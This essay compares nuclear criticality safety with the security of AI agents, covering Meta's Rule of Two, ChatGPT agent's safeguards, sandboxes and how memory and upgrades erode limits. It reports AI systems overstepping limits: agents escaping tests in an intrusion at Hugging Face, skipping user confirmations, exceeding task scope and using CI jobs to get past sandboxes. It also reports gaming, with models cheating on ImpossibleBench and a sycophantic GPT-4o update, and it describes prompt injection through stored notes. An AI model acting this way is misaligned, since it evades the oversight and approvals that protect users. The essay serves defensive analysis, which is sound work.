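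The rule has another gap when agents have memory, because it counts properties one session at a time. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blog post, asks whether "change state" includes an agent's own stored notes. The blogger guesses that it doesn't, but thinks including them would be crucial for agents with a permanent scratch pad. Suppose an assistant reads a stranger's web page on Monday and saves a planted instruction as a note. On Tuesday it opens the note in a new session with access to private files and outgoing mail. If the note counts as trusted, neither session has all three properties, yet the instruction has reached an agent that can carry it out. To close the gap, the operator would have to treat notes as untrusted whenever the session that produced them had read untrusted material.

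A more practical complaint is that many useful agents need all three properties. People want an email assistant because it can read strangers' messages, check them against earlier correspondence and reply. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective. For now it recommends conventional software controls and human approval, and it is researching whether other AI agents could give that approval.

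Approval by a person and approval by another agent are both administrative safeguards. A person who sees fifty requests a day may stop reading them, and Meta itself gives the example of a user blindly confirming a warning. An approving agent doesn't get tired, but it may be vulnerable to the same planted instruction as the agent it supervises. Willison distrusts such defences and calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers keep trying until something works.

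### How many changes the Rule of Two requires

The Rule of Two is weaker than double contingency if we treat planted instructions as a normal condition. An example is Email-Bot with properties A and B. It receives hostile mail and has access to the inbox during ordinary work, so only the list of trusted recipients prevents a leak. If somebody wrongly adds an attacker's address to that list, the bot can send private mail to the attacker with no further failure.

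The arrangement therefore keeps the agent safe in normal conditions but leaves it one change away from the forbidden outcome. That change may be unlikely, but double contingency requires two. An operator could meet that requirement by also restricting the bot's input, so that it had only property B, or by adding an independent barrier, such as an outgoing mail server with its own list of permitted addresses. Either option makes the bot less useful or more expensive.

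Email-Bot with B and C might meet double contingency if both steps of an attack are unlikely. An attacker would have to take over a friend's account, and the model would then have to obey the attacker's instructions. Meta calls its rule a supplement to older principles, such as giving a program only the privileges it needs, and recommends further layers of defence wherever a single layer is likely to fail.

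### The launch of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had to make similar choices for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, three months before Meta published its rule. The agent combined the abilities of an earlier product that researched questions on the web and Operator, which clicked through websites. It also had a terminal for running code and could connect to outside services such as Google Drive. It therefore had all three of the properties in Meta's rule, because it could read strangers' web pages, reach private files and act on websites.

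OpenAI recognised that the combination mattered. It warned that prompt injection could have a greater impact than in previous launches because the agent had "access to more tools simultaneously". It did not remove any of the three properties altogether, but narrowed several affordances at once:

- It switched off memory, so that a planted instruction couldn't extract what ChatGPT remembered about the user.
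- It let the terminal fetch only images and certain datasets, such as commonly used government data.
- It trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the world, such as buying something or sending an email.
- It added a "watch mode" for sensitive websites, such as email and banking. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

The first two limits are engineered safeguards. The confirmations are administrative because they depend on the model issuing a request and the user reading it. Watch mode mixes the two because software enforces the pause but can't make the user pay attention.

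These limits mattered because ChatGPT agent's model often failed to resist attacks on its own. In tests with the visual browser, it avoided leaking data already in the conversation in 78% of cases, and data it first had to fetch in only 67%. An Operator model based on o3 scored 80% and 75%, though it was worse at ignoring irrelevant instructions. These scores are for the model alone, without the product's filters, monitors and other protections.

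The confirmation results look much better:

| Action | How often the agent asked first |
|---|---|
| All actions that needed confirmation | 91.0% |
| Sending high-stakes messages | 99.9% |
| Editing permissions, such as those on shared documents | 100.0% |
| Completing financial transactions | 100.0% |

OpenAI believes the new agent's true rate is higher than the 91.0% it scored, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The two Operator models scored 90.8% and 92.1%, so the new agent was not clearly better or worse. It also passed all eight tasks that OpenAI gave it with a high risk of revealing sensitive data by mistake. With so few tasks, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 31% (at 95% confidence).

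Multiplying the two failure rates could understate the risk, because the same model decides whether to obey the planted instruction and whether to ask the user. An instruction that misleads the model about the first decision may well mislead it about the second. If an attack gets past the model 33% of the time, and the model fails to ask before one high-stakes message in 1,000, both failures would occur together about once in 3,000 attacks, but only if they were independent. The confirmation tests also covered mistakes, not attacks, so the model may fail to ask more often when it is under attack.

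Confirmations also can't help when the user wants something forbidden, because the user will presumably approve it. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts. It refused 89% of the time, compared with 98% for the o3-based Operator.

As a precaution, OpenAI treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, because earlier models were already close to that threshold. It judged that several recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together take a model across it. Nobody at Mayak had added up the missing uranium in this way before the 1957 accident.

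Outside testers found signs that the tools contributed to this improvement. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological threats, found that the agent did better than o3 on tasks that benefited from searching and comparing many sources, and about as well on tasks that didn't benefit much. On ten very hard questions requiring an extensive literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to o3.

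### Which limits lasted

OpenAI has since withdrawn the product. Its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that OpenAI introduced on 9 July 2026.

The terminal restriction did not carry over. Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*, a guide for university staff and students, describes code execution with internet access, files that persist between sessions, and sub-agents that handle parts of a task. A news summary from baeke.info (2026) reports that Willison found the agent can download software and contact outside services, and that its default settings appear to allow every web domain. Files also show up instantly in other sessions running at the same time. Willison (2026) calls the product "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful".

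The history of the memory limit is less clear. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that OpenAI disabled memory at launch but also lists stored memories and chat history among what the agent can access. That list may describe ChatGPT in general. Later agents do have memory. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe "dots", introduced on 29 September 2026, as agents that keep working between conversations, each with its own cloud computer, memory and connected apps. For businesses, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists memory among the data an agent can use if the customer has enabled it.

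Supervision has also loosened. Watch mode kept users at their screens while the agent was logged in to a sensitive website. Since August 2026, users of ChatGPT Work have been able to sign in to some websites, hand over a task and walk away. They can also set a task to start automatically when a new email arrives, which may let a stranger trigger it.

According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent still asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. Permission to visit a website doesn't cover these actions. Workspace agents need human approval by default for actions that change data, though the person who builds the agent can alter this.

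OpenAI had said from the start that it might revisit the limits on memory and the terminal. Its later agents brought back memory and dropped the terminal restriction. These changes removed two engineered limits and left an administrative one in place, though a criticality engineer would prefer to give up the administrative limit first. Better models may justify some of this, since Astra resists planted instructions far more often than ChatGPT agent did. OpenAI has also added engineered safeguards. Users type passwords into a form that sends them straight to the remote browser, so the model never sees them, and this browser can't use accounts already open on the user's device.

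### Switching off several tools together

In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting that applies several stricter limits at once. It was designed for people at high risk of attack, such as executives and security teams, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting disables agent mode and deep research, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and prevents code written in its Canvas editor from using the network. ChatGPT can still browse the web, but only through stored copies of pages, so that no live request can carry private data to an attacker.

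In Meta's terms, Lockdown Mode mostly removes property C. Hostile text can still reach the model, and an instruction planted in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, but the attacker has fewer ways to send anything out. Because software enforces the limits, they work even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

The package has gaps. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it leaves memory and file uploads unchanged and doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On personal accounts, a user can switch the package off for a single chat, much as the workers at Tokai-mura could use another vessel. In managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, so administrators must choose which to allow. OpenAI advises them to avoid apps they don't trust, and to let a trusted app write data only where no attacker could see the result.

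Even with the setting on, OpenAI warns of remaining risk from "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". Spera's framework has the same weakness when a rule is missing. Removing several tools together is still useful, because switching them off one at a time would require the user to know which combinations are dangerous, and might leave a way out if the user forgot a tool.

### Advice from Google and Microsoft researchers

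Google's published approach combines both kinds of safeguard. Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive wrote the framework, which Willison (2025) reviews in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*. They recommend that every agent have a clearly identified human controller, powers limited to its purpose, and actions that people can observe. A research agent, for example, shouldn't be able to alter financial accounts. They also want general-purpose agents to gain and lose permissions according to the task, so that an agent helping with creative writing can't delete files.

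Willison finds that last idea intriguing but doubts that it will work well. He expects that another AI model would have to decide which permissions a task needs, and a planted instruction might influence that decision. A fixed list of permissions is cruder, but a planted instruction can't influence it.

The framework's first layer of defence is a policy engine, ordinary software that intercepts each action and applies fixed rules. It might block purchases over $500, require the user's approval for those between $100 and $500, and let smaller ones through. It might also stop an agent from emailing outsiders after reading something suspicious. Willison likes this arrangement because people who have to approve everything soon click "yes" without thinking. The framework also lets the rules depend on what the agent has already done. Otherwise, an agent could spend $4,500 in 50 purchases of $90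 without anyone's approval.

In the second layer, AI models look for signs of trouble. Díaz, Kern and Olive acknowledge that such models can't provide guarantees and are not enough on their own for critical or irreversible actions. Willison questions whether they are worth adding at all. That seems too strict, because a second layer that catches most attacks reduces how often anyone has to rely on the first, as long as nobody counts it as an independent contingency without evidence.

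Each of these measures slows an agent down or restricts what it can do, as narrow vessels and mass limits do in a plant. Goel, who works at Microsoft, rates six common measures:

| Measure | Security | Autonomy left | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves sensitive actions | High | Low | High |
| Sandbox | High | Medium | Low to medium |
| Fixed rules on tool use | Medium to high | Medium to high | Low to medium |
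| Credentials limited to the user's own permissions | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium |
| Filters on what the agent reads | Low to medium | High | Low |
| Filters on what the agent produces | Low to medium | High | Low |

These are Goel's judgments, not measurements, and he says they depend on the setting. If they are roughly right, operators of agents face an easier choice than plant managers. In a plant, the safer vessel may greatly reduce production. For an agent, a sandbox offers about as much security as human approval, with less delay and more autonomy. But the sandbox also blocks access that some legitimate tasks need.

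OpenAI also advises users to use a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the job. An app's possible failures are usually easier to list than a browser's. OpenAI's older advice for ChatGPT agent was to enable only the apps needed for the current task and to avoid open-ended requests to check one's email and "handle everything".

### When one unlikely change is enough

The companion standard ANSI/ANS-8.10 relaxes double contingency where shielding and confinement protect people, allowing designs in which one unlikely change, rather than two, could lead to a criticality accident. Shielding absorbs radiation, and confinement keeps radioactive material from escaping. Keeping people far enough away can replace some or all of the shielding.

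ANS said in reply to an inquiry that nobody outside the shielded area should receive more than 10 rem during and after an accident, and nobody outside the wider restricted area more than 0.5 rem. Ten rem is about a fiftieth of the dose that killed the Los Alamos experimenter in 1945. Past accidents behind shielding have mostly cost money and interrupted work, and the standard allows managers to accept a higher likelihood of an accident if they find those consequences acceptable.

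Plants that rely on the exception should keep such processes to a minimum. If safety depends mainly on administrative requirements, such as remembering to add a neutron absorber, staff should write the procedures so that no single unintended departure from them can cause an accident. While people are inside the shielded area, for instance to carry out maintenance, the ordinary standard applies.

A sandbox offers AI operators a similar trade. Suppose a coding agent works on a copy of a program, with no network connection and no passwords. If it deletes everything, the operator throws the copy away and starts again. Requiring that such a loss be possible only after two unlikely changes would be excessive, as it would be for a process behind a thick wall where nobody works. In *Living Dangerously With Claude*, Willison considers a sandbox the only credible solution for coding agents exposed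 to all three parts of his trifecta.

Like shielding, reversibility can justify a lighter rule, but it helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Shielding protects people during an accident whether or not anyone notices it. If an office keeps backups for 30 days and an agent's deletion goes unnoticed for six weeks, the deletion is permanent. Some actions can't be undone at all. The organiser of the surprise party can restore yesterday's seating plan, but can't undo an invitation that the guest of honour has already read.

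### Where sandboxes differ from shielding

Engineers can calculate how much radiation will pass through a concrete wall and compare the result with 10 rem. Operators have no such unit for the harm an agent could cause outside its sandbox, so they can't show in the same way that the sandbox is adequate. They can list the connections that cross the sandbox's boundary and test each one, but the list may be incomplete.

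A capable agent also differs from radiation in that it may search for gaps, simply because a way out helps it finish its task. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) discusses the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their tests. An operator who relies on a sandbox therefore has to ask whether the agent inside could defeat it, a question that doesn't arise with a concrete wall.

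Things inside a sandbox can need protection too. Nuclear shielding works because nobody is in the room with the hazard. If an operator puts customers' records in a sandbox for an agent to analyse, however, the records are in there with the hazard, which is the agent. Without network access, the agent couldn't send the records to a stranger, but it could still corrupt the only copy.

Some sandboxes also have gaps that are easy to overlook. Goel describes agents that run in a restricted container but can start automated jobs that test and release software. Those jobs run outside the container, often with passwords for live systems, so an agent can use them to do what the container blocks. A person can also bypass the sandbox by copying an agent's code out of it and running that code on a company server.

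The nuclear rule about entering shielded areas suggests that an operator could accept one contingency while the agent works on disposable copies, but apply the full rule to anything that connects the sandbox to something valuable. Such connections include jobs the agent can start, passwords it receives and work that people take out. For the coding agent, this would mean that its code could damage a live system only after two unlikely and independent changes, such as a reviewer missing a fault and an automatic test failing to catch it.

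## Reviewing the limits when something changes

A limit that satisfies double contingency may stop doing so when somebody changes the process. Staff therefore have to repeat the process analysis before they alter an existing process, because the old analysis holds only for the vessels, materials and working methods it covered.

The requirement works only if staff recognise a change when they make one. Three accidents described by McLaughlin and colleagues show how staff can fail to do so. None of the plants was working under the modern American requirement, because two of the accidents happened before the standard included it and the third happened in Russia.

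### A stirrer at Los Alamos

About a month before the accident at Los Alamos on 30 December 1958, the laboratory's criticality safety committee reviewed the whole area where staff recovered plutonium from slag and other poor residues. The area still used wide tanks, which the laboratory planned to replace with pipes about 15 cm across. Administrative safeguards had kept the tanks safe for more than seven years, so the laboratory considered those safeguards good enough for the six to eight months until the pipes were ready.

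By late December, staff had interrupted the usual flow to take the annual inventory and find out how much plutonium remained in each vessel. In the process they washed unexpected plutonium-rich solids, which needed separate handling, out of two vessels and into a third. They later moved what was left in the third vessel into a tank one metre wide.

The solutions in this area usually contained less than 0.1 g of plutonium per litre. Acid in the transferred liquid probably broke up an emulsion already in the tank, leaving a solvent layer with 3.1 kg of plutonium on top of a watery layer with only 60 g. The solvent layer was 203 mm thick, and at 210 mm it would have been critical.

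Then somebody switched on the stirrer. It pushed liquid up the wall of the tank and made the solvent layer thicker in the middle, where it probably became critical within about a second. Two or three seconds of stirring mixed the layers so thoroughly that the plutonium was too dilute for a chain reaction. An operator who had been looking into the tank through a sight glass died 36 hours later.

Switching on a stirrer is a normal condition, so it can't count as a contingency. Any unlikely changes had to happen before that. The two candidates were the arrival of the solids and the separation of the layers, and both resulted from the same washing-out. During an inventory, people spend a few days moving material in ways that the ordinary process doesn't involve, though staff may not think of this as a change because it happens every year. The accident at Y-12 six months earlier had also followed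 an inventory. Workers there were testing the narrow vessels for leaks because they had taken them apart and cleaned them for the count.

### A new washing method at Wood River Junction

The change at Wood River Junction in July 1964 was deliberate. The plant had opened in March, and its designers had expected each charge of solvent to last six months to a year, but it lasted about a week. To clear a backlog of contaminated solvent, a supervisor let operators wash it in a mixing vessel 46 cm wide instead of in bottles 13 cm wide. The supervisor allowed this only for solvent with no more than 800 parts per million of uranium.

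The plant's licence didn't cover washing this solvent by any method, so the regulator had approved neither the bottles nor the vessel. Nobody from the regulator had visited in the 131 days since the plant opened.

The new method no longer used a narrow vessel for protection and relied entirely on the limit for uranium. Two operators washed 10 to 12 bottles each this way without trouble. On 23 July, however, staff took apart a faulty evaporator and found a plug of uranium crystals in a pipe. They dissolved the crystals, drained the solution into bottles identical to those used for the solvent, and labelled the bottles correctly. The solution was more than 200 times as concentrated as the limit for the wide vessel allowed.

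Each change was fairly safe without the other. The wide vessel was safe for weak solvent. Under the old method, picking up the wrong bottle would probably have done no harm, because bottles of the same width already held the concentrated solution safely. On 24 July an operator asked whether he should wash some solvent, and his supervisor told him it wasn't necessary. He took a bottle anyway, perhaps only because he wanted an empty one, and poured concentrated solution into the wide vessel. The bottle's label was found on the floor near the cart he had used.

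An hour and a half after the accident, the plant superintendent switched off the stirrer while trying to make the vessel safe. The running stirrer had held the liquid in the shape of a whirlpool, and as the whirlpool subsided, the solution apparently went critical again. He and the supervisor received doses of about 60 and 100 rad, and they learned of the second burst only because those doses were too high to explain otherwise. A general rule about stirrers would not have helped, because the accident at Los Alamos had been caused by starting one, so staff needed to know what each action would do to this liquid in this vessel.

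### Richer uranium at Novosibirsk

The accident at Novosibirsk on 15 May 1997 took more than ten years to develop. The plant etched the surfaces of fuel rods in chemical baths and pumped the used liquid into two tall, flat vessels designed to be 10 cm thick. The vessels were approved for uranium enriched to at most 36%. Around 1986 the plant switched to 90% without consulting the regulators, who still didn't know about the change in 1997. McLaughlin and colleagues give the 1986 date in their description of the accident, but say elsewhere that the limits had changed 13 years before it, which would be 1984.

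The vessels, pipes and etching method stayed the same. Each batch left a little uranium behind, which slowly formed a crust and a sludge at the bottom of the vessels. Staff controlled the number of rods, the temperature, the strength of the chemicals and the time in each bath, but they never measured the uranium in the used liquid, because the records listed nearly all the equipment as safe by shape. But the vessels had bulged to a thickness of 13.2 cm in places. According to the design calculations, the two vessels needed at least 100 kg of uranium-235 to go critical, but they went critical with about 17 kg.

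The plant had a warning in 1996, when staff found 5.5 kg of solid uranium oxide in another vessel in the same system. Some of the uranium was enriched to only 36%, so the deposit must have been growing since before the switch. Staff dissolved it but didn't look for similar deposits further along, mainly because the safety limits for those vessels didn't require monitoring. The chain reaction flared up six times in 26 hours, but nobody received a significant dose.

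A proper review in the 1980s might have led to stricter limits for the richer uranium. It might still have missed the bulging, which nobody had decided on and which probably happened gradually. Requiring a review before each change covers only the changes that people know they are making. Slow changes need regular measurement, and after the accident the plant began to monitor the condition of the vessels and the uranium in them.

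Several other accidents came soon after a change. The Electrostal accident happened 12 days after the plant restarted with richer uranium, and the April 1957 accident at Mayak happened two months after the plant adopted a new cleaning method. McLaughlin and colleagues note that many accidents occurred during non-routine work, but consider the number too small for strong conclusions. The record also leaves out the changes that went well.

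### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI developers also combine changes that look harmless one at a time. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update, which had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

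OpenAI often makes such an update by testing many small adjustments to training separately, combining them into one model and then testing that model. Training uses several reward signals to score the model's answers and steer it towards high-scoring ones. The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. Its additions included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

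Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the clicks probably made the shift larger. The company also saw cases where a user's stored memories made the model more sycophantic, but had no evidence that they generally did.

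This resembles two vessels that pass inspection separately and go critical together, except that OpenAI did test the combined model. Its standard tests generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems. In this respect the update was more like Novosibirsk, where for years staff controlled several quantities but never measured the one that mattered.

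Some expert testers did say that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was a weak safeguard against this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had gone into the training. If users reward flattery, their clicks push the model towards it in training and then make the result look good in the trial, so a common cause affects both the product and its inspection.

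OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the new version. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. Being able to undo a change this quickly is an advantage of software, since nobody can take back a burst of radiation. But restoring the old version doesn't undo what people did on the model's advice in the meantime.

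The company then changed how it approves updates. It added tests for sycophancy and said that problems such as deception or unreliability could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the other results looked good. It also planned early trials with volunteers for some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected fairly subtle effects. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations.

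The update caused a behavioural fault but gave the model no new dangerous capability, so it is only a partial parallel to a combination of affordances. The explanation is also tentative, and OpenAI describes no experiment that left out one change at a time to test whether the combination caused the fault.

### What builds up in an agent's memory

An agent with memory changes as it works, even if nobody updates it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term "reusable influence" for a stored item's power to affect what an agent does later.

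 The items that *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* covers include saved notes, rules for carrying out a task and skills the agent has learned.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured whether ordinary, harmless memories make agents less safe. When they ran an email agent on a mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations mounted as the company approached collapse. The same happened with an agent without memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. Simply counting mistakes over time therefore would not have shown whether memory made the agent less safe.

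They therefore froze the agent's memory after every 200 messages and gave the agent the same 40 test requests each time. They also ran each request with no memory. They blamed memory for a violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe part to something the agent had stored.

The violation rate generally rose as memory grew, even without an attacker. In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, the rate reached about 30–50% for memory designs that search widely through old material and stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a design that favours recent messages. Shuffling the messages left most of the upward trend in place, so the amount stored seems to matter more than the order.

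In one case, an assistant had stored two authorised emails offering severance pay of £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. It summarised the amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

These rates are much higher than an ordinary office should expect, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had already caused a violation with at least one memory design. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. An AI judge decided which answers were unsafe, and its decisions matched people's about 91% of the time.

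A second experiment tested agents that work directly on a user's computer. Each agent had saved a note on how to do a routine job, and following the note could expose passwords. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes raised the rate of exposure in all seven combinations of model and software platform, and no agent ever flagged the problem. GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in 2 of 20 tests on one platform and 6 of 20 on another, a difference that may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise in all seven combinations.

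*The Memory Trap* (2026) reports a related fault, in which agents apply a remembered request far beyond its original purpose. After a user asked them to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, agents later skipped it on high-stakes tasks too. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, stronger Claude models cheated more when they had memory. The experiments used mostly one family of models, in scenarios designed to bring out harm, so they show that the fault exists but not how common it is.

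The skipped confirmations matter because OpenAI's later agents still rely on asking the user before certain actions. Memory could weaken that safeguard without anyone changing a setting.

### Whether capabilities are ever removed

Agents can accumulate tools as well as memories. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents that write their own tools are subject to an "irreversible capability ratchet", in which a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the agent's library through all later versions. This is an argument about how such agents work and does not measure how often people remove tools.

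*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) suggests why removal is difficult. Agents summarise and rewrite what they store, so it is hard to tell where a skill came from. Deleting everything derived from one bad experience may also discard useful abilities. There is some experimental evidence that self-modifying agents become less safe. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites Shao and colleagues, who demonstrated this through changes to the model, accumulated memory, corrupted tools and degraded workflows.

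"Irreversible" is too strong for products a company controls, because the company can switch features off, as OpenAI does in Lockdown Mode. But OpenAI restored memory and dropped the terminal restriction in its later agents, which fits the weaker claim that developers add capabilities more readily than they remove them.

Even the weaker claim is a problem for anyone checking combinations. Giving a 21st affordance to an agent that has 20 creates 20 new pairs and 190 new triples, and doubles the number of possible sets. In Spera's framework, adding a tool never reduces what a system can reach, so an operator who adds tools without removing any may move closer to completing a minimal unsafe set but never further from it.

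Some software already requires a review before an agent gains a skill. Lin and colleagues compared OpenClaw, which holds new skills until a person approves them, with Hermes, which can write skills from its own experience and accept them itself. They gave both systems 40 pieces of harmful material. Hermes saved all 40 as skills when it used its own review process, while OpenClaw held all 40 for approval. This is good evidence that the approval step is hard to bypass, but the test didn't measure how often a busy person would approve a harmful skill.

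Nobody can repeat a full analysis every time an agent saves a note. The contents of a vessel in a nuclear plant also change with every batch, so plants analyse the whole permitted range in advance. They treat anything within that range as a normal condition and need a new analysis only when something falls outside it. An operator could likewise set a maximum size or age for an agent's memory and test the agent at that maximum. The limit would have to apply to the total, because at Mayak in 1957 every batch could stay within its tolerance while uranium kept accumulating in the vessel.

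### A new model with the same permissions

A model upgrade is harder to plan for because this one routine change can alter what the agent can do with every affordance. The agent keeps its tools, memory and permissions, so a list of its affordances looks the same before and after.

An upgrade can expand what Sharkey and colleagues call an agent's absolute capabilities, and its contextual capabilities grow with them. A new tool doesn't expand absolute capabilities. The Novosibirsk plant made a change similar to an upgrade when it processed 90% enriched uranium in vessels approved for 36%.

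A modest improvement can have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose a task has five independent steps and the old model completes each one half the time, while the new model completes each one 90% of the time:

old model: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

new model: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The agent's success rate on each step has less than doubled, but its success rate on the whole task is 19 times as high. An operator could no longer count the agent's success at a harmful task as an unlikely change.

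An upgrade can also open a new route to the forbidden outcome. Suppose the organiser of a surprise party keeps the planning notes away from the office assistant but lets it see room bookings and catering orders. The old model doesn't connect them. The new one notices a cake and a reserved room on the guest of honour's birthday, infers that there is a party, and adds it to the guest's calendar.

In Spera's framework, the upgrade added a rule under which bookings and orders together reveal the party. If somebody adds a tool whose rules are known, a program can quickly recompute what the agent can reach, but after an upgrade, somebody first has to discover the new rules.

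If an agent and its reviewer run on the same model, an upgrade changes both at once. It may improve both, but it could also introduce a weakness they share. After the upgrade, the reviewer's past record is weaker evidence, because it describes a different model checking different work.

Upgrades often make agents safer in some respects. Astra, for example, had a lower rate of unauthorised transactions. But OpenAI held back the next version because it exceeded the scope of its tasks. An operator can't tell from the version number whether a particular limit has become safer.

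### How quickly a review goes out of date

How long a review stays useful depends partly on how fast models improve. METR studied that pace at Anthropic from August to October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models are now getting better at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives that period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

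The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. These figures imply very different intervals between reviews:

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Time needed for a year of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 10.9 months |
| 1.4 times | 8.6 months |
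| 2 times | 6 months |
| 2.9 times | 4.1 months |

On the central estimate, an operator who used to review an agent's limits once a year would now have to review them every six months to see the same amount of change between reviews. The figures are too rough to set a schedule by, because much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. An operator's agent also improves in jumps, when a new model replaces an old one, so reviewing the limits at each upgrade makes more sense than reviewing them on fixed dates.

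Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Who retests an agent, and when

Developers test some changes more than others. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes standard tests, hands-on checks, safety tests and small user trials for new versions of its models. It adds tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, when a model may be among the most capable. It also has people try to defeat the safeguards of such models and of products that introduce risky new features. Those features would presumably include some new tools.

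Much therefore depends on an early judgment about how important a change is. OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle. Process analysis has no exemption for subtle changes, although staff still have to recognise that they are making a change. Sharkey and colleagues similarly propose auditing any change in affordances, but that trigger alone would miss an upgrade that leaves affordances unchanged.

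A developer's tests can't replace the operator's own, because the developer doesn't know the particular mixture of files, tools and mail rules in one office. An operator who uses another company's model also depends on the developer to say when it has changed, whereas a plant manager knows when richer uranium arrives. OpenAI admitted that its release notes for the April update included too little about what was different. Even an operator who knows about a new version can test it safely only if the old one remains available in the meantime.

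Retesting every limit after every upgrade would be expensive, so an operator could start with those that relied on the old model's weaknesses or good behaviour, such as an instruction to ask before making a payment. Withholding a network connection depends much less on the model, but even a sandbox that contained the old model needs another test, because a more capable one may find a way out that the old one missed.
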